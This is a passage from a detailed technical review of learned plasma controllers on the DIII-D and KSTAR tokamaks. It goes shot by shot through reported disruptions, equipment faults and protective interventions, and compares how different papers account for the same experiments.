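Shot 193277 counts as both an intervention and a disruption under the counting rules. Seo and colleagues do not report an abort. The shot is the clearest published case of a protective limit causing a learned controller to fail. Unlike the protection system in TCV shot 87970, the limit worked as the team had set it, and the mistake was training the network without it.

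Seo and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they do not report repeating the shot with a lower limit. A further power cut might not have saved the plasma. They describe the instability as difficult to avoid and note that lowering the pressure can itself cause tearing under some conditions. A deeper cut might also have pushed the plasma into L-mode. The network could still request changes to the triangularity, but the team does not discuss how it used the plasma's shape in the last half-second.

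The length of the warning is also uncertain. A model that predicts only 25 milliseconds ahead can give a longer warning if its estimate rises early and stays high. But Seo and colleagues count the 300 milliseconds back from the disruption in shot 193277, and they do not say when that disruption happened. In shot 193273, the disruption came half a second after the tearing mode. If the delay was as long in 193277, the warning would have come after the tearing mode appeared. They may have meant 300 milliseconds before the tearing mode, since they describe the model as forecasting it.

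Seo and colleagues report only one 300-millisecond warning, in shot 193277, and the controller failed to avoid the instability in that shot. Princeton Engineering's *Using AI to wrangle fusion energy* (2024) nevertheless describes a 300-millisecond warning as plenty of time for the controller to avoid an instability.

Seo and colleagues plot tearability against the beam power that the plasma received, so readers learn about the blocked requests only from the text.

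### The two shots that reached the end of the flat top

In shot 193280, with k = 0.5, the network adjusted the beam power and triangularity as the plasma changed. The plasma reached the planned end of the flat top, and βN recovered towards the end. The plasma's time-integrated pressure was higher than in the cautious reference shot 193266.

The estimated tearability stayed just below 0.5, as intended. However, this estimate came from the model the team had used to train the controller, and it was sensitive to measurement errors. Changing the density measurements by 10% changed the estimate by about 20%. An estimate of 0.45 could therefore have been as high as 0.54, above the threshold.

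The magnetic measurements are better evidence, because they detect tearing modes directly. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that these measurements showed no tearing modes in the controlled shot, and that the controller sustained βN with less beam power than the reference.

The network in shot 193281 had the highest threshold, 0.7, and raised the pressure more aggressively before 3.5 seconds. The tearability then reached about 0.7 and did not fall again, but the plasma reached the planned end of the flat top without a disruptive instability. Seo and colleagues do not state whether any limit on beam power affected shots 193280 or 193281, so this report lists the interventions in both as "not stated".

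The network with the most cautious threshold, 0.2, lost its plasma, but the one with the least cautious threshold did not. Seo and colleagues argue that keeping a plasma stable for a long time requires an optimal threshold, and they present 0.5 as a good compromise. But they describe only one shot at each threshold, and shots 193207 and 193208 had opposite results with almost the same settings. The failure at 0.2 also involved the lower limit on beam power, so a network trained to work within that limit might have done better at the same threshold.

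### Shot 193282 and the loss of current control

ITER will use radiofrequency heating as well as beams, so the team tested whether the controller would work with both. In shot 193282, they added a steady 1.8 megawatts of radiofrequency heating near the plasma's center, while the network continued to control the beam power and triangularity.

At 3.1 seconds, the machine suddenly lost control of the plasma current and q95 rose from 3 to 4, so the plasma no longer met the conditions of the ITER baseline scenario. The tearability briefly exceeded its threshold at 3.2 seconds. The plasma disrupted before the planned end of the flat top because its current was too low.

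Seo and colleagues write that the loss of current control was unintentional and "not directly related to AI control". The network did not control the plasma current, which supports this. But they do not identify what went wrong, so readers cannot rule out an indirect connection. For example, they describe the network's changes to the plasma's shape as quite large compared with typical adjustments, but do not discuss whether these changes affected current control.

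The shot counts as a disruption in the control window because the network was still operating after the current fault, although the reported cause was outside the network. The fault does not count as an intervention because nothing in the published account suggests that it changed or blocked the network's commands. Seo and colleagues do not mention an abort.

The paper presents the recovery in tearability as evidence that the controller is robust. The network may have helped, but the shot does not separate its effect from that of the rise in q95, which could also have contributed because tearing is less likely at a q95 of 4 than at 3.

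### The tally for the session

Seo and colleagues report that every shot before they began using learned control disrupted, except shot 193266, and that only shots 193277 and 193282 disrupted afterwards. They plot the sequence of shots in an extended data figure but do not state in the text how many shots were in either group.

The shot numbers give only a rough idea of the totals. Two of the four learned-control shots described in the paper disrupted. The paper does not describe 193278 or 193279, two of the six shot numbers from 193277 to 193282. If both were successful learned-control shots and the session ended with 193282, then two of six learned-control shots disrupted. The size of the earlier group is even less certain. The 11 shot numbers from 193266 to 193276 may include shots in which no plasma formed, and the session may have started before 193266.

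The earlier group includes some shots in which the team had planned to use learned control, but a tearing mode appeared before the network took over. Seo and colleagues therefore grouped these shots with those that had no learned control. This makes sense when judging the network, which could not have prevented a tearing mode that already existed. But the shots still belong in the total number attempted, and Seo and colleagues do not report in the text how many there were.

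In shots 193207 and 193273, the plasma disrupted about half a second after the tearing mode appeared. If a mode appeared just before the planned handover, the plasma could have disrupted after the network took control. Under the counting rules, that disruption would fall in the control window, even though the mode began before the network took over. Seo and colleagues do not say whether this happened in any shot. They also give no handover times in the text, so readers cannot calculate the total time under learned control.

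This grouping also means that every plasma in the later group had reached handover without a tearing mode, which is one reason the tally is weak evidence that the controller helped. Seo and colleagues also report that βN, added up over each shot, was higher on average under learned control. This result is not independent of the disruption count, because a plasma that disrupts early has less time to accumulate βN.

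Later summaries report the success but omit the two disruptions under learned control. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues show the k = 0.5 case alongside the two reference shots. The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) says the controller successfully maintained stability, but gives no shot counts.

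## What do the other DIII-D learned-control experiments report?

Besides the tearing-mode controller of Seo and colleagues, researchers have run learned software on DIII-D to control the plasma's shape, pressure, rotation and microwave heating. Their papers report one disruption under learned feedback, in shot 191611. They also describe several equipment faults, but most of the papers do not mention whether a limit, a protection system or an operator interrupted learned control.

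*Machine learning control for disruption and tearing mode avoidance* (2020) is a forerunner of this work. Fu, Eldon and colleagues fed the output of learned algorithms back to the control system. According to AIP, a publisher of physics journals, this helped the system maximize the normalized pressure, βN, while avoiding tearing modes and high-current disruptions in the ramp-down.

### Shape control at the end of other experiments' shots

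Conventional shape control on DIII-D reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements and then corrects errors. Subbotin and colleagues replaced both steps with a neural network that reads raw signals from magnetic probes, flux loops and coils, and commands the shaping coils directly. This was the first use of deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D.

The team prepared four controllers, each trained to hold a target shape from an earlier shot.

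| Controller | Reference shot | Magnetic sensors | Simulated plasma during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL24 #1 | 200563, H-mode | 56 probes, 38 loops | Cooled during each run |
| RL24 #2 | 186093, L-mode | 56 probes, 38 loops | Cooled during each run |
| RL25 #1 | 193593, H-mode | 48 probes, 30 loops | Kept a constant pressure, different in each run |
| RL25 #2 | 193593, H-mode | 46 probes, 23 loops | Kept a constant pressure, different in each run |

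A plasma shifts outward as its pressure rises, so training the RL25 networks at many steady pressures prepared them better for strongly heated plasmas. Each controller also depends on how DIII-D's patch panel connects the power supplies to the coils. If engineers rewire the panel for a new plasma shape, the team needs a different network.

Shot 201381 was a proof of concept with half a second of learned control. The fast vertical loop stayed on to help hold the plasma in position. In shot 201382, the team extended the control window to 3 seconds, three times the longest simulated run. They also switched off the fast vertical loop 3 seconds into the shot, so the network had to keep the plasma vertically stable without it. Control quality did not change noticeably before the end of the discharge. Subbotin and colleagues do not say in the text when the network took control, so it is unclear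 how long it ran without the loop.

In shot 201382, the network kept the center of the plasma on target, but the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. The plasma expanded because it had more heating than in the reference shot, which raised its pressure, and because the network drove 15% less total current through the coils. This is a control error, not an intervention or an abort.

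Shot 201395 tested the L-mode controller outside its training conditions. The controller's reference shot had only short bursts of beam heating at 2 megawatts, but the test plasma was in H-mode with a continuous 7.5 megawatts. The network held the shape with larger errors, which disappeared after the beams went off at 5 seconds and the plasma returned to L-mode. The beam switch-off was not an intervention, because the network did not control the beams.

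The RL25 controllers did better in a second session, keeping the shape within about 1.5 cm of the target and the center within 1 cm. Neither changes in beam power nor the injection of frozen pellets visibly affected the position of the plasma's center or its X-point. Pellets can also be used to mitigate disruptions, but here they were a disturbance, and the plasma survived them.

Subbotin and colleagues give error statistics for 11 RL25 shots, using only the last 100 milliseconds of learned control in each. The average shape error for RL25 #2 was below 1.2 cm in most cases. The typical X-point error was 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically. They attribute the vertical error to the electric current near the plasma's edge, which affects the X-point but was not controlled during training.

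The three numbered RL24 shots and these 11 bring the paper's total to at least 14. Subbotin and colleagues do not mention an intervention, abort or disruption in any of them, and they do not give the number attempted. The only "terminations" they report happened in the simulator, which ended a run when the shape error exceeded 16 cm. They suggest that a future power plant could treat any state outside the training range as a failure and activate machine protection, but they do not describe doing this in the DIII-D tests.

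Testing at the end of a shot also made the task easier in one respect. Conventional control had already brought each plasma through the ramp-up and part of the flat top, and the team designed the networks to take over when the shape was close to the target. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the networks would perform over a whole shot.

### PACMAN's protective steps

Many of DIII-D's other learned controllers run in PACMAN, the framework described in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. Each PACMAN cycle passes through four blocks of software, for inputs, models, controllers and outputs. A learned controller's command can fail to reach the plasma at several points along the way.

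The input block can stop a model from running, and the output block can withhold conflicting commands or clip out-of-range ones. The software also informs the operators after a conflict.

The mid-level software can reject a request for beam power, and it turns the requests it accepts into on-off patterns for individual beams. This arrangement copies the DIII-D control room, where experimenters make requests to physics operators, who may tell them that a plan isn't feasible.

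These steps prevent bad commands, but they do not provide a fallback controller. PACMAN's developers suggest adding default actions later, such as a designated ramp-down. One of the controllers used a 50-millisecond cycle, so skipping one cycle leaves 100 milliseconds between commands. PACMAN is also too slow to handle VDEs, which can develop in less than a millisecond.

The paper presents five experiments.

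| Experiment | What the software commanded | Shots identified | Reported outcome | Failures or skipped cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and internal transport barriers (well-insulated regions inside the plasma) | Beams and microwave heating | 204975 | Ran at the required 50 ms cycle | Not stated |
| Tearing-mode suppression | Microwave mirrors | None | Tested in experiment | Not stated |
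| Prediction of bursts at the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; a separate controller used the prediction | None | Tested in experiment | Not stated |
| Alfvén eigenmodes (waves driven by fast particles) | Beam power | One ramp-up, not numbered | Tested in experiment | Not stated |
| Rotation and density profiles | Beams, microwave heating and gas | None | Accurate control of both profiles | Not stated |

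The developers call all five applications successful but refer readers to other papers, several of them still in preparation, for most of the results. Their own paper mainly describes software, so the lack of any mention of skipped cycles is weak evidence that none occurred.

Two of the experiments had additional ways to override the learned part. Operators could replace the edge-burst prediction with a preset test signal to check how the rest of the system responded. Doing this while the controller was acting on a plasma would count as an intervention. The Alfvén controller limited how quickly the beam power could change and kept it between a minimum and a maximum. The developers do not report how often either feature affected a shot.

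### A disruption during pressure control

In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) trained a beam controller entirely on historical data. They used 15,534 DIII-D shots to build a neural network that predicts the plasma's state 100 milliseconds ahead. A second network then learned to control the simulated plasma by adjusting the beams' total power and torque.

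The controller had targets for βN and for the difference in rotation speed between the surfaces where the safety factor q equals 1 and 2. Physicists think a larger difference makes the plasma more stable. The reward depended only on how close the plasma came to these targets, with no separate penalty for a tearing mode or a disruption.

Shot 191614 tested a learned plan with a constant 3.6 megawatts of beam power and 2.1 newton-metres of torque, chosen using the prediction model. The plasma came very close to the βN target of 1.75, but the rotation difference stayed below its target. Char and colleagues do not mention a disruption in this shot.

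In shot 191611, the learned controller adjusted the beam power to follow a series of rising βN targets. It overshot the last one slightly, and βN began to oscillate. A disruption made the fluctuations worse, and all control was lost.

The team later found a bug in their setup. From 4.5 seconds onward, when beam use was high, the power changed by more than the controller had requested. Char and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the oscillation, which is plausible because a controller tends to overshoot when its corrections have too large an effect. They do not claim that the bug caused the disruption.

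They also replayed the shot in their learned simulator. In many of the simulated runs, the plasma never reached the second βN target of 2.5, which was high for this type of shot, and the controller kept adding power. In the runs that did reach 2.5, βN neither overshot nor oscillated, which supports the idea that the bug caused the oscillation. But the failed runs show a weakness in the controller, because adding power to a plasma that is losing confinement could bring it closer to a disruption. The target may also have been too high.

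Shot 191611 counts as a disruption in the control window. The bug is harder to classify because it changed the effect of the network's command, but no limit, protection system or person overruled the network. Char and colleagues do not state whether the error arose before or after the command reached the beam system. This report therefore records it as a fault, like the stuck power supplies on TCV.

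In shot 191616, the beam power was fixed at 5 megawatts and the controller adjusted the torque to follow falling targets for the rotation difference. It tracked these targets much less well. At 4 seconds it correctly reduced the torque, but the rotation difference then fell too quickly and the controller raised the torque again. Char and colleagues do not report a disruption.

One of the two feedback shots in the paper therefore disrupted. The team ran out of time to test DIII-D's existing pressure controller on the same setup, so it is unclear whether that controller would have avoided the disruption. The paper describes only three shots from a range of six shot numbers, leaving out 191612, 191613 and 191615.

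### Two accounts of the same tearing-mode session

Microwaves can suppress a tearing mode by driving current where the mode would grow. Devices called gyrotrons generate the microwaves, and mirrors aim them. Driving this current continuously uses more power than necessary, according to the conference abstract *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D*. Researchers have therefore tried aiming the microwaves at that location only when a learned model predicts a tearing mode.

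Rothstein and colleagues describe such a controller in their conference summary. Until the predicted probability crosses its threshold, each gyrotron drives current away from the center of the plasma, which helps sustain the desired operating conditions. They compare one shot under this control with one without it. The controlled plasma avoided the tearing mode and kept a higher βN. They do not give the shot numbers or the number of attempts, and they mention no interventions.

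*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of an 11-shot session with this type of control (199597 to 199607). In the uncontrolled reference shot, 199597, a tearing mode appeared at 2.7 seconds. Shot 199606 had the same settings, except that the microwaves moved to the q = 2 surface whenever the model predicted a tearing mode. No tearing mode occurred in that shot.

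*Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* covers eight of the same shots but describes a different method. Sonker, Capone and colleagues kept the microwave aim fixed during each shot and chose a new aim between shots with DynaBO, a machine-learning method. DynaBO is a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to select the next experiment.

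DynaBO represents the microwave heating as a bell-shaped curve with a center, width and height. For each possible curve, a statistical model estimates how long the plasma would last before a tearing mode appeared, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The method selects the curve with the highest value of

μ + ασ

where α sets the weight given to uncertainty. A high α favors settings that the team knows little about, while a low α favors settings that already look good. After each shot, the team added the measured heating and the time to the tearing mode to the model's data.

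The two papers disagree about the results of three shots.

| Shot | Tearing avoided, according to the DynaBO paper (stable time) | Account in *Interpreting AI for Fusion* |
|---|---|---|
| 199597 | Not listed | Uncontrolled reference; tearing mode |
| 199598 | Not listed | Unstable, as predicted |
| 199599 | Yes (4.57 s) | Unstable, as predicted |
| 199600 | Not listed | Stable with extra microwave power |
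| 199601 | Yes (4.63 s) | Stable with extra microwave power |
| 199602 | No (2.11 s) | Tearing mode that the model failed to predict |
| 199603 | No (2.15 s) | Tearing mode that the model failed to predict |
| 199604 | Yes (4.59 s) | Missing from the shot-by-shot account |
| 199605 | No (1.51 s) | Tearing avoided by moving the microwaves |
| 199606 | No (3.51 s) | Tearing avoided by moving the microwaves |
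| 199607 | Yes (3.65 s) | Tearing avoided by moving the microwaves |

The disagreement over 199606 may come from different definitions of a tearing mode. Sonker, Capone and colleagues found one very late in that shot, just before the planned reduction in heating, and it caused very little loss of pressure. Farre-Kaga and colleagues labeled their training data with a stricter rule, which required magnetic fluctuations to stay above 12 gauss for 50 milliseconds. A small, late mode might not meet that rule. This explanation fits 199605 poorly, because the DynaBO paper gives that shot the shortest stable time of all, and it does not explain 199599.

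The papers also conflict over what happened during the last three shots. These shots had a learned controller if the microwaves moved in response to a real-time prediction, but if the aim was fixed in advance, they followed a learned plan and the question of interventions does not apply. The two teams overlap, so they may have combined the methods in a way neither paper explains. Both the results and the type of control in this session remain uncertain until the researchers publish an explanation that reconciles the papers.

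Four of DynaBO's eight shots avoided tearing, a reported success rate of 50%. Sonker, Capone and colleagues compared this with 61 earlier DIII-D shots with similar settings, of which 47 had tearing modes and 14 (23%) did not. The "117% improvement" in their abstract is the relative increase in the success rate from 23% to 50%. The tearing rate fell from 77% to 50%.

The comparison is weaker than the headline figure suggests, because the earlier shots ran under different machine conditions and with microwave settings chosen by hand. However, the team began by recreating a shot known to have torn, so their starting point may have been harder than the average earlier shot. They acknowledge that eight shots are too few for statistical significance. The mean stable time rose from 2.4 to 3.3 seconds, but this increase depends on the same disputed shots.

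The denominator also excludes shot 199600, which Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe as stable, as well as the reference shot and shot 199598. By their account, four of DynaBO's eight shots succeeded, even without counting 199604. The two papers therefore report similar success rates for partly different sets of shots.

Farre-Kaga and colleagues report an 82% success rate, but it measures the model's predictions, not the control. They judged the model correct in nine of the 11 shots. In three of those nine, it predicted a tearing mode, the microwaves moved and no mode appeared, which is also what would have happened if the prediction had been a false alarm. A false alarm is less likely because the uncontrolled reference shot did develop a tearing mode under the same conditions. But a single comparison cannot rule one out, since two nearly identical shots in earlier work by Seo, Conlin and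 colleagues had opposite outcomes.

None of these results is a disruption rate. The DynaBO results list only tearing modes, which can reduce the pressure without ending the plasma. Sonker, Capone and colleagues write that they ramped down and ended each shot after a few seconds, but do not state whether any plasma disrupted first.

### Rotation control and failing gyrotrons in the 2026 papers

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, 2026) extended Char and colleagues' approach to the plasma's whole rotation profile, from center to edge. Their network controlled the beam power, beam torque, gas and total microwave power. They trained it on 25 slightly different models of the plasma, built from about 18,000 past shots, so that it would not rely on the errors of any one model.

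In the one real shot presented, 203022, the network took over at 1.5 seconds, and the target rotation dropped at 3 seconds. The network increased the gas sharply and reduced the torque slightly, and the plasma slowed. The change in torque did not last, but the team suspects that the plasma settled into a slower state by itself after the initial push.

At 4.5 seconds the target changed again, and the rotation near the center jumped. Sonker and colleagues found no clear evidence of tearing modes or large collapses of the core temperature. At about 5.2 seconds the rotation moved back toward the target, but the controller did not contribute to this. They also report a consistent offset from the target throughout the shot. They attribute much of the difference between the experiment and simulation to the input data. They trained the network on smooth profiles calculated after each shot, but the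 real-time profiles were noisy.

The team had problems with the gyrotrons and the beams during the session. They do not identify the affected shots, so readers cannot tell whether the machine carried out all the network's commands in shot 203022. They mention no disruption and describe their real-world testing as limited. An earlier conference abstract by Sonker, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, refers to success in "initial shots", plural, so there was probably at least one more shot.

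*Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment mainly about gyrotron failures. The controller, ECHO, receives a target for how the microwave heating should vary across the plasma. A neural network predicts where each gyrotron would deposit its heat at different mirror angles, and an optimization program searches for the angles and power levels that would bring the heating closest to the target. ECHO repeats this every 50 milliseconds, using only the gyrotrons that are still working.

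In shot 205838, ECHO was controlling five gyrotrons when one failed at 3.6 seconds, just as the target changed. The error rose, then fell as ECHO rearranged the other four. ECHO calculated the new arrangement quickly, but the mirrors took about 150 milliseconds to move into position.

Another gyrotron failed in shot 205907. ECHO again calculated new settings, but an error stopped the mirrors from responding before 2 seconds. Farre-Kaga and colleagues make clear that the recovery they plot for this shot is a calculation of what would have happened if the mirrors had responded. Only shot 205838 shows a real recovery from a failed gyrotron.

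Two other shots tested how accurately ECHO aimed the heating. In shot 205902, the measured center of the heating was within 0.05 plasma radii of the target. In shot 205905, the team lowered the magnetic field until half of the target region was out of reach. ECHO compensated by steering the mirrors until it no longer could, and the error then grew.

The lost gyrotrons count as equipment faults under the counting rules, unless a protection circuit switched them off, which would make them interventions. Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe them only as failures and do not report an abort or disruption in any of the four shots. ECHO also ran in other experiments that the paper does not describe.

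### Reported events by paper

The shot totals in this table should not be added together, because the DynaBO paper and *Interpreting AI for Fusion* describe the same session. The controlled shot in the conference summary may also come from that session.

| Paper | What was controlled | Shots | Interventions reported | Disruptions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbotin and colleagues | Plasma shape and position | At least 14 | Not stated | Not stated |
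| *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* | Five different tasks | 1 numbered; total not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Char and colleagues, feedback | Pressure; rotation difference | 2 | Not stated; beam bug in 191611 | 1 (191611) |
| Char and colleagues, learned plan | Beam power and torque | 1 | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Rothstein and colleagues, conference summary | Microwave aim | 1, not numbered | Not stated | Not stated |
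| Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025 | Microwave aim | 11, including the reference | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sonker, Capone and colleagues, 2025 | Microwave aim, fixed before each shot | 8 | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Sonker and colleagues, 2026 | Rotation profile | 1 | Not stated; gyrotron and beam problems in the session | Not stated |
| Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2026 | Microwave heating profile | 4 | Not stated; gyrotron failures in 205838 and 205907 | Not stated |

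## What do the KSTAR learned-control experiments report?

KSTAR has superconducting magnets and can hold a plasma much longer than TCV or DIII-D. *Overview of the KSTAR Experiments and Future Plan* (Nam, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an H-mode shot of 102 seconds. Researchers first used reinforcement learning on KSTAR to plan shots. Later teams put neural networks inside its feedback loops, but gave them narrow tasks, such as dividing current among magnetic coils or predicting where a microwave beam will deposit its heat. The best-documented case is shot 31873, in which a partly learned controller suppressed bursts at the plasma's edge without a disruption. Most accounts of the other experiments give little information about how the shots ended.

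### Plans for a target pressure

*Feedforward beta control in the KSTAR tokamak by deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a way to reach a chosen normalized pressure, βN. Jaemin Seo is the lead author of both this paper and the 2024 paper on avoiding tearing modes in DIII-D.

The team first trained a neural network on five years of KSTAR data to simulate how the plasma responds to the machine's settings. The network was an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier moments in a sequence. The team then used this simulator to train a second network, with a higher reward the closer βN came to the target. This produced a schedule for the plasma current, shape and heating power.

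The schedules were learned plans, so operators could examine them in full before the shot and had no learned feedback to override. The abstract does not mention whether anyone edited a schedule before it ran. Tracey and colleagues also describe this work and Seo's 2022 follow-up as constructing feedforward trajectories.

Seo's doctoral thesis, *Tokamak operation trajectory design with deep reinforcement learning in KSTAR* (2022), covers three tests of pressure control on the real machine. Its table of contents lists βN targets of 2.4 and 1.8 for the first, 2.7 for the second and 3.5 for the third. Seo reports that the plasma met its target within the tolerance range, which the abstract does not define. When heating was limited, the plan improved confinement by adjusting the plasma's shape.

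*Machine-Learning-based 0D Parameter Control on KSTAR*, a 2021 conference abstract by Seo, Na and colleagues, reports that changing the plasma's shape alone could control βN. The best result was a βN of about 3, with energy confinement about 2.5 times the standard value for L-mode. That βN is below the thesis's highest target of 3.5. Neither abstract connects the two figures, so the plasma may have fallen short of the target, or a later shot may have done better.

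### Plans for several targets at once

Two plasmas with the same βN can have very different currents and magnetic fields. Seo and colleagues' 2022 paper therefore extended the method to several targets at once.

*Simultaneous control of multiple 0D parameters by using deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Na and colleagues) describes an early version with targets for βN, q95 and the internal inductance, li, which rises as the current concentrates in the plasma's center. The planner chose nine settings: the plasma current, the power of three heating beams, and five measures of the plasma's position and shape.

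In each round of training, the simulated current and shape moved to their new values over one second, while the beam powers changed immediately. The plasma then had another second to settle before the simulator calculated the reward:

R = −rms[(βN − target)/0.1, (q95 − target)/0.4, (li − target)/0.04]

Here rms is the root mean square of the three terms. The divisors put the errors on a common scale, so an error of 0.1 in βN lowers the reward as much as an error of 0.4 in q95 or 0.04 in li. The reward is 0 if all three match their targets and −1 if all three miss by exactly these amounts.

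The settling time matters because li takes about a second to respond, and its slow change also affects βN. In simulation, the planner allowed for this delay by steering the plasma along an indirect path, and reached three different combinations of targets this way.

The thesis reports a test on KSTAR itself, with targets for q95, li and βp (another measure of plasma pressure). Seo writes that the plan brought all three to their targets. The abstract gives no error figures or shot number.

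Reviewing the 2021 work in *Recent progress in tokamak plasma control based on reinforcement learning*, Kim (2023) notes that the planner cannot avoid instabilities that its simulator, an LSTM network, cannot predict. A plan could therefore lead the real plasma into an instability that never appeared in training.

Kim's own simulations suggest that a fixed plan would also cope poorly with random variation in the plasma. He trained two learned controllers in a different KSTAR simulator, with a βN target of 2.75. Both could approach the target when the simulator was deterministic. When it included random variation, neither could raise βN above 2.2, even though they could respond to changes in the simulated plasma, which a fixed plan cannot do.

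Seo's KSTAR tests probably took at least four shots, three for pressure and one for several targets. The abstracts do not give the number of shots or report whether any ended early or disrupted. Abstracts have little room for such details, so the omission is very weak evidence that the shots ran to the end. The 2021 abstract mentions that the team discusses the method's limitations as well as its successes.

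### Suppressing bursts at the plasma's edge

In *Highest Fusion Performance without Harmful Edge Energy Bursts in Tokamak*, Kim, Shousha and colleagues (2024) used a learned model inside a feedback loop. The steep pressure drop at the edge of an H-mode plasma can collapse repeatedly and throw bursts of heat at the wall. Extra coils can suppress these bursts by adding a small magnetic field that varies around the torus. But this field also reduces the plasma's performance and can cause a disruption if too much of it reaches the core.

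The distribution of current among the coils makes a large difference to the outcome. *An Overview of 3D Field Optimization for Control of Transport*, by Snipes, Butt and colleagues, compares four KSTAR shots in which the team deliberately introduced a magnetic field error and tried different preset corrections. Shots 26025 and 26573 developed locked modes and disrupted. Shot 26026 avoided a locked mode but still had large edge bursts, and shot 26027 had neither. None of these shots had a learned controller, so this report does not count their disruptions.

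Kim and colleagues' controller combines a learned model with a conventional rule. The model, ML-3D, sets the ratios between the currents in KSTAR's three rows of coils and the alignment of their fields around the torus. The rule sets the overall field strength based on a light signal that spikes with each burst. It raises the current until the bursts stop, lowers it until they return, then raises it again. The aim is to find the weakest field that still suppresses the bursts, because a weaker field reduces performance less.

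ML-3D approximates a physics program that calculates how the plasma responds to the coils. The program takes tens of seconds, while ML-3D updates its answer every millisecond. The team trained it on 6,790 simulated cases and tested it on another 1,700. It learned to reproduce coil settings that keep the field in the core small relative to the field at the edge. It did not learn from the outcomes of real shots, so its protection against disruptions depends on the physics program being right.

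### Shot 31873 and the limits on the coils

In shot 31873, the controller started at 4.5 seconds without a preset pattern of coil currents. It suppressed the bursts by 6.2 seconds. The plasma's performance fell at first but had almost recovered by 8.7 seconds.

Kim and colleagues measure performance with G = βN × H89/q95², where H89 compares the plasma's energy confinement with a standard value. ITER needs a G of about 0.4. The paper describes four other shots in detail, none of which had a learned model in the control loop.

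| Shot | Tokamak | Distribution of coil current | G after first suppression | Improved G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31873 | KSTAR | Set by ML-3D | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 26004 | KSTAR | Preset | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 190736 | DIII-D | Preset | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 190738 | DIII-D | No learned part described | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 191754 | DIII-D | No learned part described | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Kim and colleagues also report more than 30 shots with the adaptive scheme across the two machines. These shots tested the conventional adjustment of field strength and, according to the section describing them, used a preset field pattern. Readers could mistake them for tests of machine learning because the abstract presents it as part of a scheme used on both tokamaks, but only shot 31873 clearly belongs in a count of learned control.

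Snipes and colleagues write that the controller in shot 31873 maintained suppression until the end while avoiding disruptions. The disruption column can therefore show zero instead of "not stated". Their statement is not independent confirmation, because Kim and Snipes co-authored both papers.

The claim of continuous suppression is less certain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method inevitably produces several bursts while it searches for the best field strength. They do not state in the text whether any occurred in shot 31873 after 6.2 seconds. A returning burst would count as a loss of suppression, not as an intervention or an abort.

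A low-pass filter smoothed ML-3D's commands because rapid changes could damage the coils. This filter was a normal part of the controller, not an intervention. Kim and colleagues say the coils' operating limits also restricted ML-3D's ability to improve the field further in shot 31873. The paper does not make clear whether the control system clipped any commands to keep them within those limits, so an intervention in this shot is possible but unconfirmed.

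KSTAR can also end a shot automatically while edge control is working as intended. Snipes and colleagues explain that the added field lets more fast particles escape and heat the limiter, a component that protects the wall. If the limiter reaches 600 °C, the machine shuts the plasma down. Neither paper reports such an abort in shot 31873.

*Machine learning-based preemptive RMP control for ELM-crash suppression in KSTAR plasmas* describes another learned component, a real-time algorithm that decides when to switch the field on and does so while the edge pressure is still building up. Timing matters because a field applied too early can prevent the plasma from entering H-mode. Snipes and colleagues report that a controller combining this kind of detector with adaptive field control kept βN above 2.4 for about four seconds.

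KSTAR has since installed a tungsten divertor, the part of the wall that receives the plasma's exhaust. Nam and colleagues report successful tests of an upgraded edge controller with the new divertor. However, they found suppression harder to reproduce than with the old carbon wall, and not reliable enough for long shots. They do not give the number of attempts or failures.

### Aiming a microwave mirror

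In *TorbeamNN*, Rothstein, Kim and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to help aim KSTAR's microwave heating. The plasma bends the beam, so the controller has to calculate where the microwaves will deposit their energy. The physics program TORBEAM can do this during a shot, but it takes about 10 to 20 milliseconds per calculation, compared with less than 0.06 milliseconds for each TorbeamNN network.

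The networks only estimate where the beam ends up. A conventional controller compares that estimate with the target height and moves the mirror based on the present error and the error accumulated over time. The mirror is now the slowest part of the loop because it takes about 20 milliseconds to start moving after a command.

The team trained the networks on TORBEAM runs that used plasma conditions from 336 KSTAR shots and mirror angles chosen at random within each mirror's safe range. The team does not describe a check that would limit or reject a command during a shot.

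In the first test, the mirror followed preset angles while TorbeamNN calculated the beam's destination without controlling anything. After the first three seconds, its estimates differed from the full program's by an average of 0.28 cm. Earlier estimates differed much more, which the team attributes to faulty magnetic data in the comparison. The team started feedback control at 5 seconds, after the ramp-up, when conditions were steadier.

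Feedback could steer only one of the three microwave sources during the experiments. In the feedback shot shown in the paper, the controller kept the beam on average within 0.535 cm of the target between 5.1 and 15 seconds, even as the team changed the mirror's other angle. Feedback continued until the end of the shot.

This gives the shot about 10 seconds of learned control, compared with 3 seconds in DIII-D shot 201382. The DIII-D task was more demanding, however, because the network had to keep the plasma in place, while an error by TorbeamNN would at first only send heat to the wrong part of the plasma.

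Rothstein and colleagues do not mention an intervention, an abort or a disruption. The tracking data make a disruption before 15 seconds very unlikely, but the paper does not state how the shot ended. It also does not report how many shots the team used to tune the controller, and early problems would be most likely to appear in those shots.

### Disruption warnings and newer learned controllers

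KSTAR has systems that can predict a disruption and respond during a shot. Nam and colleagues describe DECAF, which monitors the plasma for events that tend to precede disruptions. It had two types of real-time event detector in 2022 and later eight. Some detectors can change the plasma's shape or heating to avoid a disruption, and one can trigger gas injection to mitigate one.

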